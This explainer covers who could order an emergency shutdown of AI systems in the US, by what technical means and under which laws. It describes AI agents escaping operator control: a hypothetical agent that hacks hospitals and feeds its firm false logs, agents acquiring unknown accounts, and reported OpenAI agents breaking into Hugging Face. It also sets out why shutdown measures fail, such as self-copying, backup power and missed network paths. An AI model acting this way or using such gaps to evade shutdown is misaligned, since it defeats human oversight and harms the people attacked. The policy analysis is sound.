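# Who could order an emergency shutdown of AI systems, on what evidence and at what cost

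## What emergency measures could stop a dangerous AI system?

An emergency shutdown of AI forcibly stops an AI model, the data center it runs in or the networks it uses because someone in authority believes the system has become dangerous. A government would impose one by issuing a binding instruction called a shutdown order. Planners worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In 2026, the subject moved from research papers into bills before Congress. That same year, a US Commerce Department order took two models offline, and OpenAI agents under test broke into another company's systems.

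*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the argument that people can always switch a computer off: that they identify the danger in time, that it sits on components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. Blocking one account or one model harms few bystanders, but it may do nothing against a system that has already copied itself to machines the block doesn't reach. Cutting off a whole country's internet reaches many more of the places where copies could run, but it also cuts off the hospitals, banks and utilities that depend on it, which could create a greater hazard than the AI system.

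### What there is to switch off

A model is a program that has learned from data how to produce text, code or actions. What it learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers kept in ordinary computer files. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model, and any number of copies can exist at once. Running a model is called inference. A person or another program sends a request, and chips calculate a response from the weights. The weights do nothing without inference, so most emergency measures target the machines that run a model rather than the files.

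Data centers are buildings that house those machines and supply them with power, cooling and network connections. Some belong to AI developers. Others belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, which rent out computing, or to colocation operators, which rent space and electricity to customers who own their machines.

Several parties can shut down an AI system. A developer can stop inference on servers it controls and revoke the access keys it has issued. A cloud provider can end a customer's rental and halt the rented machines. The operator of the building can cut power to a rack, a hall or the whole site, and the utility can disconnect the line that feeds it. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, nobody can stop every copy without finding every machine that runs one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University,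 adds that running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the sites that could have trained it.

In one hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer controls neither the retrained copy nor the hardware. The firm cannot revoke all of the agent's accounts because no complete list of them exists. The remaining options are to act on the data center building, its network links or its electricity supply.

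### The measures in order of breadth

Most of these measures have no track record against a runaway AI system, so the speeds are estimates from how the equipment works.

| Measure | Who carries it out | How fast | Can it be reversed? | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes | Yes, at once | That customer's other work |
| Throttling | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes | Yes, at once | Little; other users may get slower service |
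| Model suspension | Developer, or each company hosting a copy | Minutes to hours | Yes, while the weights survive | Every product built on the model |
| Data-center shutdown | Facility operator | Minutes to hours; longer if a court must compel it | Yes, after a restart of hours or days | All other services in the building |
| Cutting power to a site | Utility or grid operator | The cut is quick; the effect waits on backup power | Yes | The same services, with possible disturbance to the grid |
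| Regional disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges | Uncertain; depends on reaching many firms | Yes, if done in software; slower if cables are cut | Online services across the region |
| National disconnection | All carriers with foreign links | Uncertain for a large, open network | As above | Cross-border traffic, and domestic services that rely on it |
| Global shutdown | Network operators in many countries | No demonstrated method | Unknown | Nearly everything online |

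Blocking and throttling suit a human attacker who uses a commercial model in the ordinary way. In *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji list filtering the attacker's internet address and restricting access to the model among the options. Throttling caps the number of requests or the computing power available to them. Legitimate users get slow service instead of none, but throttling will do little to hinder an attacker who needs only a few good answers. An agent with its own credentials can evade both measures, and Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

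Model suspension stops one model while the data center keeps running. A developer that serves the model only from its own machines can suspend it without outside help and restore it just as easily. Suspension disrupts everyone who has built the model into their daily work, and McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, urges organizations to plan for that disruption. Suspension does not stop copies running on other people's hardware.

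A data center can be shut down without the cooperation of the model's developer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls such a shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the system has not spread beyond data centers. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, says, "You literally unplug a cable." But the shutdown depends on the data center's operator, who may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A cooperative operator may not have to close the whole building, since a shutdown can be limited to a single chip. The disruption to other tenants depends on how precisely someone has located the system inside the data center.

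Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a proposal to build the shutdown switch into chips. Authorities would send a signal every minute, and a chip that didn't receive it would stop working. Barnett and colleagues put hardware mechanisms of this general kind in their lowest category of readiness, which covers technology without even functional prototypes, but they see no technological hurdle to data center controls.

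Cutting off outside electricity may not stop an AI system, because many data centers have their own backup supply. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators and leave grid power for air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost the grid. A secondhand account in ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes 3.1 gigawatts of data-center demand near Washington moving to backup in about 30 seconds, with lights flickering from Virginia to Chicago. If that is accurate, cutting power to a cluster of sites could disturb everyone else's supply and leave the AI system running. Generators can run until their fuel runs out, so a government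 that needed a fast shutdown would still need someone inside the building to turn the system off.

*An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes one exception, a very large AI site with no batteries or generators, which a utility could stop at once by cutting its power.

Network disconnection cuts a site, a region or a country off from the internet. Colgan and colleagues point out that disconnecting even one site means reaching many private parties, and that one missed path can defeat the effort. Disconnecting a region involves more parties and affects more bystanders. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, so disconnecting that county would have effects far beyond the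 region. At national scale, he suggests, compelling every major US backbone company to withdraw its routes might isolate the country from the rest of the world. That would make it harder for copies of an AI system to spread or coordinate across the border, but a disconnected system that still has power can keep running inference and act on anything it can reach within the disconnected area.

### Why Vermeer found no reliable global option

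Vermeer's paper, which RAND published in November 2025, deals with an extreme case. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that officials have already judged it to be a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three technical options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He excludes cutting power to particular data centers, splitting up networks and anything that requires long negotiation with allies.

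The most violent measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear warhead detonated in space induces sudden voltages in electronics on the ground. At the peak field of 50,000 volts per meter, a one-centimeter conductor picks up 500 volts, which could be enough to ruin small components. Buildings weaken the pulse, and windowless metal siding reduces the field tenfold. One detonation produces a field above three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. To other nuclear powers, this would look exactly like a first strike. The pulse could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI system.

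The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it. Operators of large networks use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the main backbone companies withdrew their announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, looks easier to shut down because nine of the 12 organizations that run its 13 root servers have US headquarters. But many other servers keep copies of the root data, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. The third way is to physically disconnect the internet, which has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10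 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI system, and people would then have to organize its eradication without the internet.

The remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing capacity that the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. A hunter/killer could have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI had to use whatever capacity it could find. But the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

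In each case Vermeer found that the conditions for success would be hard to meet, even if the threat were clear and leaders accepted great damage. He calls this desk analysis preliminary, and its result depends heavily on the requirement to act alone and fast. He says that plans agreed with other countries beforehand could make coordinated local, regional and national responses possible. A few months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had reached a similar view of the hardest case, finding it unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. These findings don't count against narrow measures used early, and Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

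### How cost, evidence and authority depend on one another

Companies can take the narrowest measures without any official's permission, but doing so costs money and weakens their competitive position, and Vermeer doubts that the incentives favor it. A government that steps in has to weigh the harm its order would do to people and services that were not its target. If a report of danger is mistaken, suspending a model would lose its users some hours of work, while shutting down a region's power could kill people. Both would be false alarms, orders given when no danger justified them. A missed alarm is a real danger on which nobody gave an order in time. The evidentiary threshold is how probable the danger must be, or what officials must show, before they act. Raising it makes false alarms less likely but missed alarms more likely, and the case for a high threshold grows with the damage a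 false alarm would do.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds this into three classes of response. Class 0 goes no further than a single data center. Class 1 restricts computing clusters, cloud regions or networks. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure over wide areas and would probably affect billions of people through interrupted medicine, food and water, so he would demand extremely strong verification and the highest level of political approval. He expects few cases between the first two classes, because a system that has left one building has probably reached many. (Gruetzemacher was a reviewer of Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate studies would be.)

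Officials also need practical details, in addition to evidence that the danger is real. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an order requires: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Officials who know which rack holds the system can cut off that rack. If they know only the region, they can't use the less disruptive measures, however sure they are of the danger.

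Gathering stronger proof and reaching a higher official both take time, and a system that is copying itself may escape the narrow measures in the meantime. Gruetzemacher concedes that high-confidence verification may not come quickly. For accidental failures, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash. People approve these in advance and can reset them quickly. He considers them generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would be a catastrophe. Against a system that actively resists, he prefers deliberate escalation, in which a higher authority approves each step and the measure stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

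That verification could take far longer than the shutdown. Copies might lie dormant on personal devices, and restoring the network before removing them would bring back the original danger, so a measure that engineers can reverse in minutes might have to last for weeks. Gruetzemacher proposes reducing the collateral harm beforehand by making food supplies, drug supplies and power systems sturdier. He argues that leaders are more likely to authorize a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

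## Who can order a shutdown under existing US law?

No US statute gives any official a general power to shut down an AI system. In an emergency, government lawyers would have to argue that one of the older powers Congress gave officials for wars, sanctions, shortages and blackouts covers a shutdown. That argument would be hardest to make for a system that an American company built, that runs on American machines and that has no foreign government behind it.

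Declaring an emergency does not by itself give the President the power to order a shutdown. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman tried to take over the country's steel mills during a labor dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. In a separate opinion that lawyers still use, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, weakest when he acts against Congress's will, and in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 applies the same principle by requiring a president who declares an emergency to name the statutes he intends to use.

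West (2021), then a senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, concludes in *Building Cyber Walls* that the Constitution alone does not let a president shut down internet networks inside the country. West argues that the president's powers as commander-in-chief deal with foreign enemies, while a shutdown order would affect Americans' own property and rights.

### Section 706 and the President's war powers

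People who talk about a presidential "kill switch" usually mean section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* as section 606. It descends from a 1912 radio law that President Wilson used in the First World War to put radio stations under the Navy. A president seems to have invoked the 1934 version at least once, because the notes in the U.S. Code list an executive order on the control of radio stations dated December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Joyce, in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed*, writes that no president ever has. No president is known to have used section 706 on the internet.

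Subsection (c) covers radio and is easy to trigger. Once the President proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency", he may close radio stations for as long as he sees fit. A serious AI incident would probably qualify. These stations include cell towers, broadcasters and satellite ground stations, but data centers send most of their traffic through cables. The President may also suspend regulations on devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which include nearly every computer, but he may close a device only if it could serve as a navigational aid at more than five miles. That limit dates from a 1951 amendment about enemies using American signals to navigate.

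Subsection (d) lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove the equipment, which sounds much closer to an AI shutdown. He must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The order can last until six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can set an earlier date by a resolution without the President's signature, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes, *INS v. Chadha*, makes that check doubtful.

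It is debatable whether a data center is a "facility or station for wire communication". The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending signals by wire, cable or a similar connection, including facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". On a broad reading, a data center qualifies because its routers and servers receive and forward traffic. On a narrow reading, the definition covers only equipment that carries other people's messages, and a data center running AI models is just a customer of the network, like an office with a telephone.

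In 2010, a Senate committee came close to the narrow reading of section 706. *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (Opderbeck, 2013) recounts that the committee accepted that the section lets the President take over wire communications and shut a network down. The committee was unsure whether he could take a smaller step, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant. An AI developer would seem to fall outside that sector too. If the committee was right, the President could use the section to take some of the most disruptive measures but perhaps none of the narrow ones.

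Opderbeck also warned that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) might strengthen the President's claim to emergency power over internet providers by claiming authority to make them treat traffic equally. That argument has since weakened, because in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband providers offer an "information service", which the FCC cannot regulate as it does telephone companies. *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws*, a law journal article on a different dispute, considers it highly unlikely that the FCC could use the Act to override state AI laws, given the Act's plain language. A president who relied on subsection (d) would therefore have a stronger legal case for closing the carriers' equipment that connects a data center than for closing the computing halls. Closing that equipment would disconnect the data center from the network but would not shut it down.

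The war requirement is harder to meet. An AI system that has escaped its developer is neither a country nor an armed group, so it is hard to see who the enemy would be. A president could argue that the system's attacks do as much damage as an armed attack, or that a foreign government may be behind them. The second argument would be easiest to make in the first hours, when nobody knew the cause. It would weaken as investigators ruled out foreign states, so the president could lose the legal power just as officials became sure that they were dealing with a runaway AI system.

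Courts might not stop a president who used Section 706 of the Communications Act to order a shutdown. Conaty points out in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* (University of Pennsylvania Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law) that neither statute nor case law workably defines "war" for this purpose. In the main precedent, *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review complaints that a president had abused a power Congress gave him. But that case concerned Wilson's takeover of the telephone system in a war that Congress had declared, so it gives less support to a president who calls a software failure a threat of war.

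Conaty is more concerned about subsection (a), which applies only during an actual war. It lets the President tell carriers which communications must have priority. By ranking some traffic first, he could throttle the rest, including that of particular data centers.

Lawyers disagree about whether section 706 already lets the President shut down the internet. West lists several writers who think it does, including Karson Thompson in *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011). She thinks they rely too heavily on statements from a single debate in 2010, when an official from the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that section 706 and other laws already addressed presidential emergency powers. She finds no evidence that Congress as a whole agreed. She warns that a president without clear authority would claim power under section 706 anyway, and that the emergency response would suffer as a result.

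The penalties would not deter a large company. Under the U.S. Code, a firm that willfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, unless it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. An individual can get up to a year in prison, which executives might take more seriously. The President has delegated most of these powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who could use them once the President makes the required proclamation.

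Congress has considered both expanding and narrowing the President's power under section 706. A 2010 bill would have let the President declare a cyber emergency and isolate critical networks for 30 days, or up to 120 if Congress agreed. Its sponsors presented it as a limit on section 706, but opponents called it a kill switch, and it failed along with its successors. Those failures could weaken a president's case in court. In *Youngstown*, Justice Black noted that Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes, and a challenger could argue that Congress had likewise rejected internet shutdowns.

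Representative Anna Eshoo later proposed much tighter limits in the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, which Congress did not enact. According to her office's summary, the President could have acted only against "an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security", and only by the least restrictive means. He would have had to notify congressional leaders and senior officials within 12 hours. The order would have lapsed after 48 hours unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including a quarter of the minority party. Those terms would suit a short outage, but a shutdown lasting weeks would have required Congress to vote within those 48 hours, while evidence was still coming in.

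### Sanctions law and foreign threats

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) underlies most US sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Each emergency lasts a year, and presidents routinely renew them. West counted 35 emergencies in force under the various statutes, the oldest from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

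Presidents have used IEEPA against cyber threats since 2015, when President Obama declared an emergency after North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures and imposed sanctions. President Trump declared another in 2019 over foreign communications equipment. Under that emergency, the Commerce Department in 2024 barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, about three months later, from updating copies customers already had. The government could use the same approach to force American companies to stop using a Chinese model if it could show that the model was dangerous.

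It would work less well against an American model because the government would need a foreign connection, such as copies running on servers abroad, a foreign customer renting the machines or a foreign thief holding the weights. A real incident could easily involve any of these. The question would be whether the connection was a substantial source of the threat or only incidental.

Congress also excluded some things from IEEPA altogether. The President cannot use it to restrict personal communications in which nothing of value changes hands, or the import and export of information and "informational materials". In 2020, two federal courts relied on these exclusions when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers, and perhaps the weights themselves, are informational materials. (Export-control law, which the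 Commerce Department used in its June 2026 order against two AI models, has separate rules.)

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly, holding that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision does not preclude a shutdown order, which would rest on the President's express power under IEEPA to "prevent or prohibit" the use of foreign-owned property. But it suggests that the justices will resist attempts to find large new powers in general language. The case also shows that a contested order can stay in force during litigation. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings, so the tariffs remained in force until the Supreme Court decided the case (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

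### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President move government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. It requires neither a foreign threat nor a declared emergency. Presidents have mostly used the Act to speed up production.

The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act provide for a "directive" that can require a company to stop producing something, stop using particular facilities or switch them to another purpose. As written, that could cover suspending a model or shutting down a data center. But the regulations reserve such orders for cases in which the ordinary system of priorities cannot meet defense needs, a condition that concerns shortages rather than dangers such as a rogue AI.

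The government might get around this by showing that it needed the computing capacity for its own use. The "hunter/killer" software that Vermeer describes would require whole data centers, and an order giving those machines to the government would also displace whatever was running on them. That would be a creative use of the Act, and a judge might regard it as a pretext. Willfully disobeying an order under the Act carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

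### Orders to the electricity system

The Secretary of Energy has two emergency powers under the Federal Power Act. Section 202(c) applies in wartime or when the Secretary finds an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power. The Secretary can then order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity without advance notice or a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

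All of those verbs are about supplying power. In a real shortage, the Secretary could probably direct electricity to hospitals and homes, leaving less for data centers. Using the section against a data center would be much harder when power was plentiful. The closest recent example is the Energy Department's July 2026 instruction to East Coast data centers, which left the computers running.

Congress added section 215A in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The term covers physical attacks, solar storms and a "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts, or is about to disrupt, the systems on which the grid depends. The Secretary may then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore the grid. The orders can bind any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure,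 and they expire after 15 days unless the President issues a new finding.

This statute is one of the better fits for a rogue AI that is attacking the grid, but it doesn't cover one that is stealing money or copying itself and leaves the grid alone. It does not require a foreign enemy, and a large data center that draws power directly from the transmission system might count as a "user". The word "malicious" could cause trouble, since a company could argue that software pursuing a badly specified goal has no malice. A court would probably not let that argument defeat an order during a blackout.

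### Federal computers and mobile networks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can have computers disconnected within hours, but only those of civilian federal agencies and of contractors who run systems for them. The Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, holds the formal power. The evidentiary threshold is low, since a substantial threat need only be "known or reasonably suspected". In December 2020, after hackers had tampered with network-management software from SolarWinds, CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products immediately.

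CISA could use an emergency directive to make federal civilian agencies stop using a dangerous model. This would suspend the model only for those agencies, which together are a very large customer. The military and intelligence agencies have their own chains of command, and CISA can only advise private companies.

Mobile networks have their own shutdown procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303. A federal communications body adopted it in 2006, a year after officials responded to the London bombings by cutting mobile service in New York's tunnels, fearing that someone might set off a bomb by phone. State homeland security advisers or federal homeland security officials can request a shutdown. A federal coordinating center then asks a set of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary and contacts the carriers. It follows a similar process to restore service.

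Most of the procedure is secret, and what the government has released is heavily redacted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked for the procedure in 2012, a year after San Francisco's transit system cut mobile service in its stations to disrupt a protest. A district judge ordered the government to release it, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold material whose release might endanger someone's life. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

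The government has described the procedure as voluntary, so it may not give anyone the power to compel a carrier to comply. It was also designed for a bomb in a known place. Turning off phones in one district would do little to an AI system that communicates through fiber-optic cables, and would stop people from calling for help. The procedure's useful parts are an agreed list of questions, a single office that knows whom to call and a plan for turning the service back on. No comparable procedure for data centers is public.

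### Governors, attorneys general and courts

Governors have broad emergency powers that vary by state. In California, home to several leading AI companies, state law lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency. The governor can then use all of the state's police power in the affected area and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay. A governor could plausibly send officers to turn off a data center. No governor has tried this with an AI system, and the order would not apply to machines in other states. After the San Francisco protest case, California also restricted communications shutdowns, generally requiring officials to get a judge's approval first except in an extreme emergency.

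State attorneys general are already active, although their tools are slower. They can demand documents, as Alabama's did when he subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). They can also sue and ask a judge for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Florida sought one in June 2026, along with damages and penalties (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of their accusations resemble earlier claims against the social media company Meta (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Those suits are mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users.

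California's suit is about loss of control. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the platform, and that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's response that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

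The suit does not appear to seek a shutdown. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the fullest account of the state's demands, reports that California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and "abate" the public nuisance, meaning remove the danger to the public. The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any resulting profits. A judge who found a nuisance could perhaps order OpenAI to suspend certain tests until it had better safeguards. That would restrict how the company develops AI, but the models it already sells could stay online.

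Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had made a more drastic request in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), one of the plaintiffs describes the aim as stopping the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. If the nonprofits won, a state judge could in effect halt work at most of the leading US labs, but they would first have to persuade the judge that a consumer-protection law allows such an order.

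The main weakness of a lawsuit is delay. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and California sued nearly four months later. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if the plaintiff shows that serious harm is about to happen. But someone has to know about the danger first, and OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

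A developer that has lost control of its system may also be unable to obey an injunction. The All Writs Act lets federal judges order a third party, such as a cloud provider, to help carry out a court's orders. The Supreme Court applied the act to a telephone company in 1977. If copies of the system have spread to hijacked computers, investigators can seek a search warrant instead. Since 2016, a single judge has been able to authorize remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI used such a warrant in 2021 to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's email software, without first asking the owners.

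This may be the best existing tool against scattered copies inside the United States. It requires probable cause, a way to find the machines and a way to delete the AI system remotely. It also assumes a crime, and criminal laws apply to people. If no human intended the break-ins, prosecutors would have to make a new argument that a crime had occurred.

The DNSChanger case shows how slow the process can be when cutting off a harmful system would also hurt its victims. The malicious program redirected infected computers to servers that criminals controlled. The government got court permission to take over those servers, but switching them off would have left the infected computers unable to find websites. West describes months of court orders and voluntary work by internet providers before the final cutoff in July 2012. She uses the case to argue for a national quarantine program with clear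 legal authority, since an emergency might not leave time for judges or volunteers.

### Speech, hearings and compensation

Even an order authorized by statute must comply with the Constitution. The First Amendment's protection of speech would matter most for a network disconnection, which silences everyone in the area regardless of what they are saying. The government would have to show an important reason for the order and that it did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A model suspension would be easier to defend. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, giving considerable weight to the government's national security concerns. It is still uncertain whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In a 2025 ruling early in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to say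 that they did.

Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes away someone's property, but there is an exception for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public, because the owner could get a prompt review afterward. A shutdown order for a data center could follow the same pattern. However, the mining law specified what inspectors should look for and how owners could appeal, and Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI.

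Compensation depends on what the government does with the property. Section 706 requires payment when the government uses or controls a facility. An owner who thinks the amount is too low gets 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The section has no provision for paying the owner of a facility that is ordered to close, and the Constitution may not require payment either. In 1942, the government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more urgent war work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. Under that precedent, the government might have to pay for taking over a data center but could shut one down without paying. Tenants who lost their services would have an even weaker claim. Eshoo's bill would have compensated both providers and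 their customers.

The table lists the measures each power could plausibly support. Where a power's use against AI is untested, the entry is based on the wording of the law.

| Power | Who orders it | What must come first | How long it lasts | Measures it could support against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706(c), radio | President | Proclamation of war, disaster or national emergency | As long as the President sees fit | Regional or national cuts to mobile and satellite links |
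| Section 706(d), wire | President | Proclamation of war or a threat of war | Up to six months after the threat ends | Network disconnection; data-center shutdown only on a broad reading |
| IEEPA | President, often through the Commerce or Treasury Department | National emergency over a largely foreign threat | One year, renewable | Blocking foreign customers; suspension of a foreign model |
| Defense Production Act | President, through the Commerce Department | A national defense need that ordinary priorities cannot meet | Set by the order | Model suspension or takeover of a data center, by an untested argument |
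| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Secretary of Energy | War or an electricity emergency | Temporary; 90 days, renewable, if it conflicts with environmental law | Reduced grid power for data centers during a shortage |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Secretary of Energy | President's written finding of a grid security emergency | 15 days, renewable | Cutting grid power to a site, if the AI system threatens the grid |
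| CISA emergency directive | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | A known or reasonably suspected substantial threat to agency systems | Until CISA withdraws it | Model suspension or disconnection within civilian agencies |
| SOP 303 | State or federal homeland security officials, with carriers' cooperation | Answers to a set of questions, mostly secret | Until officials judge it unnecessary | Local cuts to mobile service |
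| Remote search warrant | Federal judge, at investigators' request | Probable cause linked to a crime | Set by the warrant | Deleting copies from hijacked computers in the United States |
| State emergency powers | Governor | State of emergency | Varies by state | Data-center shutdown within the state |
| Injunction | State or federal judge, at the request of an attorney general or another plaintiff | Proof of a legal violation, or of imminent serious harm for a temporary order | Days for a temporary order; otherwise set by the court | Account blocks, model suspension or data-center shutdown, if the defendant can comply |

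## What happened when a US order took two AI models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic, a leading AI company, to take its two newest models offline. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries, rather than on war powers or sanctions law. Officials were worried that foreign hackers could trick a publicly available model into helping them attack computers. Neither side suggested that the models had escaped Anthropic's control. Even so, the case shows how quickly a government can get a leading AI model switched off when the developer cooperates.

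### From release to shutdown

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026, with only a limited group of companies and institutions because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same newer underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending software. Fable 5 went to the general public with added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

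Within two days, officials in Washington heard that researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Decoder reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

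The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were off by 10 p.m.

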